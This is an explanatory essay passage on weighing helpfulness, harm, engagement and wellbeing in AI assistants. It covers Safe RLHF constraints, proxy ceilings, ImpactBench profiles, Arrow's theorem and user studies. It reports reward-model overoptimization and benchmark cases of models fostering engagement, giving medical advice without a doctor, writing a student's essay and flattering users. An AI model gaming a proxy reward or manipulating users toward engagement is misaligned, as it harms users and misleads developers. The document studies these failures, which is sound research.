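*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on rewards learned from people's ratings. Refusing a dangerous request is often the safest answer and also the least helpful, so a rater who gives one overall verdict has to decide how to weigh the two. The researchers instead asked raters to rank pairs of answers twice, once for each quality, and to mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They used these judgements to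 train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

Training then maximises

helpfulness − λ × cost

where λ is a multiplier that sets the price of harm. In an ordinary weighted score, the developer would fix λ in advance. Here, the training program keeps adjusting it. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and if the average is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero.

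In an invented example, an assistant can answer a certain kind of request with X, which scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for cost, or with Y, which scores 5 and −1. The limit on average cost is zero.

| λ | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

At first λ is 0.5 and the assistant always gives X, so the average cost is 2. If each round of training adds a tenth of the average cost to λ, it reaches 1.1 after three rounds, and Y scores higher than X. As the assistant gives Y more often, the average cost falls, and once it drops below zero, λ starts to fall too. The process balances when λ is 1 and the assistant gives X a third of the time, because the average cost is then zero.

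That balance meets the limit, yet a third of the answers are harmful. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they applied it to the average instead, which lets harmless answers make up for harmful ones. They also added a constant that tightens the limit. In the example, requiring an average of −0.5 reduces the share of harmful answers to one in six, and requiring −1 removes them.

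Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, and human evaluators found that it became both more helpful and less harmful. That supports adjusting the multiplier, but it doesn't show that the assistant meets its limit on new requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method has no formal guarantee of this, and develops an alternative that aims to meet the limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which makes it harder for a good average to hide a few terrible answers.

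A similar formula may set no real limit. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its reward from a constrained optimization problem but keeps the multipliers fixed, and states that it does not solve that problem, so the reward is a weighted score. One can tell whether a developer has set a limit or a weight by checking whether the multiplier on a measure rises when that measure gets worse, as it does under a limit.

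The method can also include engagement. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a reward with separate weights for engagement, emotional alignment and safety, and adds a cost limit with a multiplier that rises when the expected cost is too high. The limit applies only to what the cost measures. If the cost measured harm to users' relationships, more engagement could not make up for a breach of the limit. But engagement could still outweigh poor emotional alignment, because both are weighted terms in the reward.

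Sometimes no behaviour can meet the limit. A company choosing between finished versions can then keep the one it already has, but a training program may go on raising the multiplier. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this by setting a simulated agent the impossible limit of never touching the ground. With ordinary multipliers, the updates kept growing until performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept training stable, though the agent still could not meet the limit.

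### Ceilings on proxies

Constraints can also stop a developer from pushing a proxy too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its replies matched the wording of human replies, and another measured whether they had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they maximised either reward alone, a separate measure of quality rose and then fell. They call the reward level at which quality starts to fall the proxy point.

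The proxy points also depend on each other. The two rewards are correlated, so the best combination of levels differed from the pair found by maximising each reward separately. A developer who tunes each signal on its own may set the limits in the wrong places.

In one version of their method, Moskovitz and colleagues used proxy points as ceilings, so training maximises each reward only up to its proxy point. In another, the points are floors, and the model stays as close as possible to its original behaviour while reaching them. In a third, they are exact targets, and the multiplier pushes a reward up if it falls short and down if it overshoots. Keeping the rewards within their useful range improved the quality measure, but that measure was an average of automatic text scores. The experiment shows that the method can work on a small model, but not that people would prefer the results.

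A ceiling would suit a signal such as thumbs-up ratings. An assistant that gets very few is probably failing its users, but one that keeps gaining them may have started to flatter. The company needs to compare the ratings with a better measure to find the level above which more approval is no longer a good sign.

### Transforming rewards before adding them

A gentler approach reshapes each reward so that very high scores add little. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each reward r with

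log σ(r − r₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and r₀ is the reward of a reference answer. The function σ turns the difference into the estimated probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. Adding the logarithms for two qualities amounts to multiplying the probabilities. If the two are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the chance that the answer beats the reference on both.

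For example, one answer might score 6 points above the reference for helpfulness and 2 points below it for harmlessness, while another scores 1 point above it on both. If the scores are simply added, the first answer wins by 4 to 2. After the transformation, the first totals about −2.13 and the second about −0.63, so the second wins. The second answer has about a 53% chance of beating the reference on both qualities, compared with 12% for the first.

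The transformed reward can never rise above zero. An answer that already matches the reference on helpfulness can gain at most 0.69 by becoming more helpful, while the penalty for falling short on harmlessness has no limit. Greater helpfulness can still offset a shortfall in harmlessness, but only up to a fixed amount. In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang and colleagues found that the transformation substantially improved results compared with adding the untransformed rewards. The reference works much like a soft floor, so the developer still has to decide how good the reference should be.

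### Guardrail metrics in A/B tests

Companies that choose between versions by A/B test often set floors through what they call guardrail metrics. A new version must not worsen a guardrail metric, such as political diversity in the earlier news feed example, even if it does better on the main target.

How much protection a guardrail gives depends on whether a company needs clear evidence of harm to block a new version or clear evidence that any harm is tolerable to release it. Suppose the company will tolerate a fall of 1 point in the relationships score. A test of a new version estimates a fall of 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.0 to a rise of 0.4. If the company blocks only versions that clearly cause a fall, it will release this one, because the interval includes zero. If it releases only versions that clearly stay within the tolerance, it will block this one, because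 the fall could be as large as 2 points. Under the first rule, a version is more likely to pass if the test is smaller, because smaller tests give wider intervals.

Small losses also accumulate. If the company compares each version only with the one before, ten successive releases could each lower a score by 0.8 points and still pass, for a total loss of 8 points. A floor at a fixed level would eventually stop the decline. Adding guardrails protects more dimensions but also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of blocking a harmless change, about 64% of harmless changes would set off at least one.

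### The dispute over the Human Development Index

Critics object that these rules still contain exchange rates and make them harder to see. The best-known example comes from the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme uses to rank countries by life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 the programme replaced the arithmetic mean of the three with a geometric mean, so that a high score in one could no longer fully make up for a low score in another.

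In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), the economist Martin Ravallion calculated the value that the index's new formula implicitly placed on an extra year of life expectancy. It was about 50 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and nearly 9,000 dollars in the richest countries.

The cause was where the scales began. The index put zero at 20 years for life expectancy and at 163 dollars a year for income, and it used the logarithm of income. With life expectancy L and income y, the value of one more year is

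y × ln(y / 163) / (L − 20)

Zimbabwe's income was about 176 dollars and its life expectancy about 47 years, which made an extra year of life worth 50 cents under the geometric mean. Income was so close to zero on its scale that a tiny increase raised the income score by a large percentage, and the geometric mean depends on percentage changes. A 1% rise in income, less than two dollars, would have made up for a fall of about three years in life expectancy. With an arithmetic mean on the same scales, the extra year would have been worth about 18 dollars. The change to a geometric mean protected the weakest score, as its designers intended, but in Zimbabwe that score was income.

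The same thing can happen with the assistant. If researchers decide that 20 is the lowest possible relationships score, and subtract 20 so that the scale starts from zero, the relationships scores for A, B and C become 10, 35 and 25. The three versions' geometric means are then 37.8, 47.3 and 45.4, so B replaces C as the highest. A still has the highest arithmetic mean, because every version has lost the same number of points.

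The geometric mean does have an advantage when a company stretches a scale without moving its zero. Doubling every relationships score multiplies each version's total by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change, whereas under an arithmetic mean it doubles the influence of relationships. A company that uses the geometric mean still has to choose where to set each scale's zero, and that arbitrary choice can change the ranking.

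Defenders of the new index replied that it measures what people are able to do and be, and was never meant to put a price on a year of life. That is a fair answer to anyone who reads the 50 cents as a valuation of Zimbabwean lives, but a weaker one to the complaint that a country's index could rise while its people died younger. Such a rise would mislead readers whether or not they put a dollar value on life. Ravallion argued that a different formula could have limited offsetting without producing most of these results, and he did not want to return to unlimited offsetting.

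Floors are open to the same objection. If relationships have a floor of 40, no improvement in mood can make up for a drop from 40 to 39, but a drop from 41 to 40 can be offset as usual. Few people would endorse so sudden a change if asked directly. Supporters can reply that a company could avoid an arbitrary number by requiring that users' relationships be no worse than those of similar people who don't use the product. That floor is easy to understand, and the company can test it with a control group.

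A company can also publish the trade-offs its limits create. In the training example, λ settled at 1, so at the limit, preventing one more unit of harm reduced helpfulness by one unit. If a floor of 50 on relationships leads the company to release B instead of C, users lose 20 points of mood and gain 10 points of relationships and 5 of independent judgement. People who think the loss outweighs the gains can then argue for a lower floor.

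## The case for keeping the dimensions separate

Publishing trade-offs lets outsiders dispute a company's minimum scores and weights. Supporters of separate dimensions would go further and drop the total score. The company would publish each version's profile, showing, for example, that version A scores 90 for mood, 30 for relationships and 60 for independent judgement. People would then choose a version and give their reasons.

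### Dashboards and the single reward signal

In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi advised the French government on how to measure social progress. It argued that countries should report present wellbeing separately from whether they can sustain it, and compared combining the two to a car dial that adds the speed to the fuel left in the tank. A reading of 90 could mean 80 kilometres an hour with 10 litres left, or 50 with 40, and the driver needs to know which. The commission also listed eight aspects of quality of life, including health, education and social connections, and asked statistical offices to publish the data people need to build their own indices.

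The commission wanted surveys to cover several aspects of the same person's life, because disadvantages can make one another worse. Separate averages for mood and relationships would not show whether the same users do badly on both. The commission also acknowledged that large dashboards lack the appeal of a single headline figure such as GDP.

amandango's blog post *AI Wellbeing Dashboard* describes a small tool that applies the idea to AI. After a conversation, people report how it made them feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices, and how far they achieved what they wanted. These questions come from rival theories of wellbeing. Asking all of them allows for doubt about which theory is right, and one measure may reveal a problem that another misses. The tool also ranks apps publicly. Ranking apps separately on each question would keep the dimensions apart, but an overall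 ranking would require deciding how much weight to give each one.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about training. They want developers to build AI that avoids harm and actively supports flourishing, and they conclude that flourishing "cannot be collapsed into a single reward signal". Several work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, though they write in a personal capacity.

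Laukkonen and colleagues begin with the disagreement about what a good life is. Aristotle described it as meaningful activity in accordance with virtue, Confucian thinkers emphasise harmony and obligations to others, and Buddhists seek freedom from craving. Psychologists who measure flourishing find that its dimensions don't reliably rise together, and that the trade-offs between them vary with culture, social position and age. What people want also changes over time, partly because of the technology they use, so a reward that fits their present wishes will go out of date. A good life can also include struggle and moral conflict, which a system built to maximise happiness might try to remove. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer systems that can represent several conceptions of a good life, point out the trade-offs between them and admit uncertainty.

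These reasons count against using one fixed reward for everyone. They don't show that an individual lacks a single scale, because people could disagree with one another even if each of them could rank every option. A separate reward for each person or community, revised periodically, would answer much of the argument. To show that a single total would fail even for one person, a critic has to show that some options can't be ranked against each other.

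### Options on a par

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

Suppose someone has used versions B and C of the assistant for months. B scores 55 on everything, while C scores 75 for mood, 45 for relationships and 50 for independent judgement. After careful thought, the user judges neither better. The company then raises C's mood score from 75 to 76, and the user still judges neither better. If B and C had been exactly equal, even that small improvement would have made C better, so they were not equal.

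This small-improvement argument doesn't settle whether the options can be compared at all. Chang thinks they can. She starts with a version like C but with a mood score so low that it is clearly worse than B, then raises the score one point at a time until it reaches C's. One point of mood seems too small a change to make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, B and C are comparable, and because better, worse and equal have been ruled out, they must be on a par.

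Critics reply that many small steps can add up to a difference that no single step makes, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain. The philosopher John Broome attributes hard cases to vagueness, which makes it indeterminate whether C is better than B. Others say that one version is better but the user doesn't know which. A company's best response depends on who is right. If the user only lacks information, more research could complete the scale. If B and C are on a par, even perfect information would not settle the choice, and the completeness axiom behind the single scale would fail.

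Parity also means that a company that updates its product often can make it worse through a series of reasonable changes. Suppose it replaces the improved C with B, since they are on a par, and later replaces B with the original C, since those are on a par too. Users end up with a lower mood score and no gain on any other dimension. To avoid this, the company has to keep the profiles of its earlier versions and reject any new version that is worse than one it has already replaced.

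### How ImpactBench builds a profile

The largest profile of this kind is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the MIT Media Lab. It tests how models behave towards users, using 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Outside experts proposed some of them, and others come from existing tests, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark. An assistant passes one of the 460 positive metrics by doing something desirable, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning. It passes one of the 349 negative metrics by avoiding something harmful, such as encouraging excessive engagement.

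For each metric, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user in a conversation of up to six turns. At set points it pushed the tested model towards failure, such as by mentioning a deadline or repeating a request that the model had refused. GPT-5.6 Luna read each finished conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Each of ten models had six conversations per metric, for a total of 48,540 conversations.

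The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the positive tests and avoided the harmful one in 53.1% of the negative tests. All ten did better on the positive tests. Their scores also varied much less on the positive tests (59% to 75%) than on the negative ones (30% to 68%).

| Area | Desirable behaviour shown (%) | Harmful behaviour avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 68.8 | 44.6 |
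| Physical | 74.3 | 61.4 |
| Social | 68.4 | 55.7 |

Each area's average hides differences between its positive and negative tests. On physical health, the models usually gave useful information, passing 73% of the positive tests, but they avoided harmful behaviour in only 35% of the negative ones, mostly because they offered diagnoses or recommended medication without involving a doctor. On bias, by contrast, they avoided discrimination slightly more often than they actively supported fairness. Learning had the lowest results, at 46% and 16%. In one conversation, a simulated student facing a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. When pressed, the model wrote the entire essay, though it later refused to invent citations.

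Some of the lowest results concern behaviour that could increase engagement. Only 1.7% of the relevant conversations avoided messages that might invite the user to carry on or come back. The rate may be this low partly because the criterion is strict. Experts who reviewed the benchmark asked for a clearer distinction between long productive use and engagement that interferes with wellbeing.

### How far experts agreed with the judge

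Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked 19 outside experts to check a sample covering 18 of the 809 metrics. The judge's verdict matched the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate test, the judge assessed the same 240 conversations three times, and its three verdicts matched for 82.5% of them.

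The experts also disagreed with one another. On four metrics with several reviewers per conversation, pairs of experts gave the same verdict (pass, borderline or fail) between 44% and 73% of the time. They agreed least on whether an assistant had helped someone learn step by step. The models also scored worst on learning, so those low scores may partly reflect uncertainty about what good teaching looks like. When asked whether the example conversations were a proper test of the metric, the experts said yes in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in 10 and said no in 3.

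The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the model that played the user, Claude Sonnet 5, were both among the ten models tested. Luna came second on both kinds of metric, behind another OpenAI model. That may reflect how the models behave, but repeating the ranking with a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison would be a stronger check. If the judge's errors affected all ten models equally, the ranking would be more reliable than the percentages.

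Every model also failed all the negative tests in one benchmark, which tests whether assistants intrude on users' planning. The researchers want to re-examine the criteria and verdicts before blaming the models. They describe the conversations as stress tests, so a failure rate of 47% doesn't mean that nearly half of ordinary conversations contain harmful behaviour. The project also didn't measure what happened to any real user.

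### How weighting changes the ranking

The main results weight every conversation equally, which gives more weight to benchmarks with more metrics. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also calculated the scores weighting every benchmark equally. The table gives the percentage of harmful behaviours avoided by the five best models.

| Model | Conversations equal | Rank | Benchmarks equal | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
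| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4 | 1 | 63.3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3 | 2 | 58.5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3 | 3 | 58.6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6 | 4 | 59.3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8 | 5 | 55.9 | 5 |

Luna falls from second to fourth when the weighting changes, even though its answers stay the same. When every conversation counts equally, a list of chatbot harms from Stanford determines 31% of the score because it has 109 of the 349 negative metrics. KORA, a benchmark on risks to children, determines another 21%. When benchmarks count equally, each of the 25 with any negative metrics determines 4%, including two that have only one such metric each. Nobody decided that Stanford's list should matter 109 times as much as a benchmark with one negative metric, or that the two should matter equally.

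Equal weighting also increases the effect of chance on the totals. A benchmark with one negative metric provides six conversations per model, so changing one verdict moves the model's total by 0.67 points. Luna trails Grok by only 0.1 points, so one different verdict could have reversed their order. Terra's lead over Luna on avoiding harm is more secure, since it holds whichever benchmark the researchers remove. On desirable behaviour, however, Luna overtakes Terra if they remove either KORA or Stanford's list.

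The researchers conclude that people should read the results as profiles of strengths and weaknesses, and warn against relying on a single ranking. Yet the project's public "AI Nutrition Label" gives each model an overall grade. Luna gets a B− with a score of 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ with 0.69. Those scores match the share of all conversations each model passed, so they have the same accidental weights. If benchmarks counted equally, and desirable and harmful behaviours each made up half the total, both models would score 65.4%.

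The label lists separate grades below the overall grade. Luna did better than Sonnet at avoiding toxicity and unsafe advice, while Sonnet did better at avoiding sycophancy and sexual behaviour. Both got a D− for supporting users' agency. A parent choosing an assistant for a teenager could use these separate grades without accepting the overall one.

But each of these grades is itself an average. The 14 topics in ImpactBench summarise 809 metrics, and someone had to decide which metrics belonged under social relationships. Listing all 809 would avoid averaging across metrics, but few people could use the list. Keeping dimensions separate therefore removes some of the hidden weights, but not all of them.

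### What can be decided without weights

A company doesn't need to weight the dimensions when one option beats another on all of them, because any set of positive weights would rank the two the same way. Pareto-optimality is based on this test. ImpactBench gives each model six scores, one for desirable behaviour and one for avoiding harm in each of the three areas. In 35 of the 45 possible pairs of its ten models, one model is at least as good on all six scores and better on at least one. By this standard, Terra beats seven of the other nine models, and no model beats Terra, Luna or Claude Sonnet 5.

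If the six scores were unrelated, one model would beat the other on all six in about one pair in 32. Many more pairs than that have a clear winner because models that do well in one area tend to do well in the others. Someone looking for the best model on these scores could discard seven of the ten before discussing which scores matter most.

The method settles fewer comparisons as the profile becomes more detailed. GLM-5.2 scores below Terra in all six areas, but it scores highest of the ten models on desirable behaviours in a benchmark of creative support. It also passed 34 of the 54 positive tests on finance, compared with Terra's 29. If those benchmarks are counted separately, Terra no longer beats GLM-5.2 on every score. The finance gap of five conversations may be chance, and adding more scores makes it more likely that a weaker model will lead on one of them by luck. Some of the 35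 clear results are uncertain for the same reason. For example, Terra leads Claude Opus 5 by only one point on desirable social behaviour.

People can settle some of the remaining cases with only a rough idea of the right weights. Claude Sonnet 5 beats Terra on just one of the six scores, avoiding social harm, by 0.6 points. If the other five scores count equally, Sonnet comes out ahead only when avoiding social harm gets at least about 87% of the total weight. People who disagree about the right weight, but agree that it is well below 87%, can therefore agree on Terra over Sonnet. They may still be unable to choose between Terra and Luna, which lead on different scores by small margins.

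Comparing versions A, B and C of the invented assistant one dimension at a time doesn't rank any version above another, because each beats each of the others on at least one dimension. Even C, which isn't the best on any dimension, beats A on relationships and B on mood. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of proofs about what AI cannot do, notes that choices with several criteria often have no option that is best on all of them.

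### Arrow's theorem and benchmarks

One way to try to avoid weights is to use only the order of the options on each dimension. Ranks have no units, so nobody has to decide how many points of mood equal one point on relationships. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that this approach has limits. His theorem concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of candidates into one overall ranking. In a 2024 paper, *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied the theorem to benchmarks by treating AI models as candidates and tasks as voters.

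Arrow proved that when there are at least three models, no rule based only on rankings can turn every possible set of task rankings into a consistent overall order while also meeting three conditions. If every task ranks one model above another, the overall order must do so too. The overall order of two models must depend only on how the tasks order those two. No single task may decide the whole order regardless of the others.

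A points system shows how the second condition fails. Each version of the assistant gets one point for every rival it beats on a dimension. A gets two points for mood, none for relationships and two for independent judgement. On the same dimensions, B gets none, two and one, and C gets one, one and none. A wins with 4 points, ahead of B with 3 and C with 2.

Suppose the company also tests two poor versions. D scores 50, 50 and 45 on the three dimensions, and E scores 52, 52 and 48. B beats both on everything, so nobody would release either. But both score higher than A on relationships, so they add more points to B's total than to A's. B now has 9 points and A has 8, although neither has changed.

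The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use the size of each difference as well as the order. With fixed scales and weights, adding D and E to the test can't change whether A's average is higher than B's. But the company then has to decide how much a point on one dimension is worth on another, which ranks were supposed to make unnecessary.

Zhang and Hardt also studied existing benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured how much the ranking of models differs between tasks in each benchmark, and how easily irrelevant changes alter the overall ranking. Benchmarks with larger differences between tasks were more sensitive to such changes. Most reasonable rules give the same overall ranking when the models rank the same on every task, but the details of the rule matter more when the rankings differ, which is also when readers learn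 most from a profile.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared how each benchmark in ImpactBench ranked ten models with how the remaining benchmarks ranked them. On a scale where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order, the median correlation was 0.73 for desirable behaviours and 0.80 for avoiding harm, so a total score is a fair guide to the broad order. But for desirable behaviour in finance, the correlation was −0.57. If the finance tests are sound, the overall ranking would mislead someone who wants financial advice.

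### Who should choose

When a profile shows a real trade-off, developers settle it by default. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell examined recommenders that companies had changed to serve values such as diversity, fairness and wellbeing. Typically, people labelled examples according to the value, and engineers trained a classifier on the labels. This worked for a variety of problems, but companies dealt with them one at a time and seldom involved users. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a "democratic deficit", in which a handful of scientists largely decide the values of widely used models. Standards bodies can widen the group somewhat. IEEE 7010 came from an international initiative that Rakova, a researcher at Partnership on AI, describes as a community of experts, but experts are still a small part of those affected.

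Users could each choose their own weights and get different versions of the assistant, so they wouldn't have to agree. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a website called the Better Life Index that compares countries on 11 topics, such as housing, health and work-life balance. Visitors give each topic a weight from 0 to 5, and the site reorders the countries to match. If a user of the invented assistant gave relationships 5 and the other two dimensions 1 each, the totals would be 42.9 for A, 55 for B and 50 for C, so the company would give that user B. Someone who weighted all three dimensions equally would get A.

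The OECD still chose the 11 topics and the scales, and an AI company would likewise choose what to measure and how. Only one or two percent of users adjusted the controls on some recommenders, so most people would probably leave the weights alone, and the company's default would apply to nearly everyone. Weights that someone sets on impulse late at night may also not be the ones they would endorse on reflection the next morning. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that an assistant may hold people to their longer-term goals if they have asked it to, but they object to a company setting those goals for them.

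Relying on individual choice also leaves out effects on others. If an assistant draws people away from a sports club, members who never used the assistant lose company too. To limit such side effects, Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, proposes that companies track established measures of community wellbeing, and links this to involving affected groups in governing the algorithms. *WeBuildAI* (2019) describes a case in which donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff of a non-profit service helped design its algorithm by building models of their own priorities. It reports that the process made the procedure fairer, improved the distribution of what the service provided, and exposed inconsistencies in the organisation's earlier decisions. However, users of a general assistant don't share a well-defined task as those groups did.

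For assistants, researchers have mostly asked the public about rules instead of weights. *STELA* describes a four-stage process for drawing up rules with particular communities and comparing them with developers' own. Laukkonen and colleagues report that Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand people, chosen to reflect the population, to draft principles for a model. The model trained on those principles showed less bias and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed a similar number of people and changed some of its rules that respondents disagreed with, but rejected other proposals as too risky.

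Lawmakers have the authority to overrule a company, which the other groups usually lack. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that governments could set broad goals for flourishing and license private regulators to check whether companies meet them. But they also argue that a central definition of the good life leads to paternalism or authoritarianism, and they contrast their approach with China's legal requirement that AI systems align with "core socialist values". Minimum standards avoid part of this danger because they leave people free to pursue different lives above the minimum. For example, a law that limits manipulation of children requires much less agreement about flourishing than one that decides how to weigh mood against friendship for all adults.

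These groups could also divide the work. Lawmakers could set the minimums, communities could help choose the dimensions, and users could settle trade-offs that mainly affect them. Each group would need the company to report the results for each dimension separately.

### Whether every decision implies weights

Defenders of a weighted score object that a company still applies weights whenever it picks one version over another, even if it refuses to state them. On this view, keeping the dimensions separate would only hide the weights from criticism.

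This is not true of all decisions. A company could reasonably release the balanced version from the earlier example, which scores 45 for both mood and relationships, even though no weighted sum of the raw scores would select it. Some other formula might fit that decision.

Even when one set of weights can explain a decision, other sets usually can too. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for mood, relationships and judgement would explain choosing B over A and C, but so would weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A point on relationships is worth three points of mood under the first set and eight under the second. The people who chose B may not have agreed on either figure, and asking them to settle on one could prolong a dispute that doesn't affect the decision.

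The objection is right that a company that publishes a profile could choose the version with the highest engagement and then justify it by whichever dimension looks good. For version A, it could truthfully say that users were happier and more independent. A fixed formula would make this harder. A company without one could guard against the problem by saying in advance which results would stop a release, and afterwards publishing its reasons and the profiles of the versions it rejected.

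Outsiders could then compare the company's decisions. If the company uses a weighted sum, choosing B over A implies that it gives relationships more than 1.4 times the weight of mood. If it later accepts a change that adds 10 points to mood and takes 10 from relationships, with judgement unchanged, that implies a greater weight for mood, so the two decisions conflict. The company may have a good explanation, for instance that relationships had improved so much by then that a small loss mattered less. If it has none, outsiders have found an inconsistency without anyone having to fix the weights beforehand.

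This kind of scrutiny suits releases, which are few enough for people to discuss, but not training, in which a program adjusts a model many thousands of times and has to choose a direction each time. Laukkonen and colleagues point to methods that train separate reward models for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, but the program still needs a rule for when these conflict. They warn that when a language model judges answers against several principles, it can become a "black-box moral arbiter". A developer could accept only adjustments that improve every dimension, but training would then stop as soon as no such adjustment remained, and the resulting model would depend on where training began.

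## Whether engagement and wellbeing come apart in practice

All four positions assume that a company can raise engagement while lowering some part of its users' wellbeing. Theoretical models, such as the one with an impulsive and a reflective self, show how this could happen, but we need evidence about users to know whether it does and which parts of wellbeing decline.

An ideal study would randomly assign people to one of two versions of a product, log how much they used it and measure several dimensions of their wellbeing for a year or more. Most researchers have done only part of this. Some took AI away from people, some changed how it behaved while keeping the amount of use fixed, and others compared heavy and light users without intervening. Most of the recent work concerns assistants and companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character.

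Researchers usually report the effects in standard deviations. If someone at the 50th percentile for loneliness becomes 0.1 standard deviations less lonely, they move to about the 46th percentile.

### Giving up AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI. They recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection.

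Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also reported more social support (0.10) and more frequent in-person contact (0.18). In daily surveys, they interacted with more people than the one-day group, and the difference grew over the two weeks. They didn't spend significantly more or less time working.

Mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly. A company tracking only those two measures would have missed the change in its users' social lives. But a trial of this size can easily miss a small effect. At a follow-up two weeks later, the estimated improvement in mood was 0.08, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so mood may have improved about as much as loneliness did.

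At the follow-up, the two-week group was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations on each, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the two weeks. These effects may take time to develop, but only 442 of the original 625 people answered the follow-up, so some of the change may reflect who replied.

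The most likely explanation for the fall in loneliness is that people asked one another for help. Some participants described getting recipes from relatives or working through ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI assistant, but such accounts made up only 7.7% of the answers to an open question about social life. People reported better social interactions in 41.5% of answers, little or no change in 42.3%, and worse or mixed results in 8.8%. An exploratory statistical analysis linked part of the fall in loneliness to more time spent socialising and greater satisfaction with it, but the researchers had not randomly assigned anyone to socialise more.

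The main estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to about twice the reported one. In the two-week group, 86% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. Money may be one reason, since people who gave up AI for two weeks earned a bonus of $80 and the others earned less than $6. If the people who left the one-day group were those whose loneliness was falling, the trial would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar results, but reweighting corrects only for differences they measured.

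Participants also knew whether they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better without it. All of them had agreed to stop using it for 40 dollars a week, so the results may not apply to people who value AI more than that.

Despite these limits, random assignment makes the trial better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of heavy and light users. It is weaker evidence about the effect of minutes of use. If each extra minute made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, but people who had spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more. People who had held an account for longer did. An assistant may instead affect people's social lives by becoming the first place they go for help, even if each visit is short.

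The design comes from earlier research on feeds. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) and a 2026 paper on Facebook and Instagram, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied people who deactivated their accounts. Zhao and colleagues cite both as evidence that leaving social media can increase offline social activity and improve subjective wellbeing. The results for assistants are similar for social contact but, so far, not for overall wellbeing. Both the feed and assistant studies compare using a product with giving it up, so they can't show what would happen if a company kept the product but ranked posts or trained answers differently.

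### Agreeable assistants and satisfaction with other people

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, which randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups for three weeks. Three groups talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that predated the sycophantic update the company withdrew. The researchers instructed the model to agree with users in one group, stay neutral in the second and challenge users in the third. The fourth group had no assigned chatbot.

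People in the three chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which someone had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Agreement is most likely to do harm in such cases, so the results may overstate the effect of sycophancy in everyday use.

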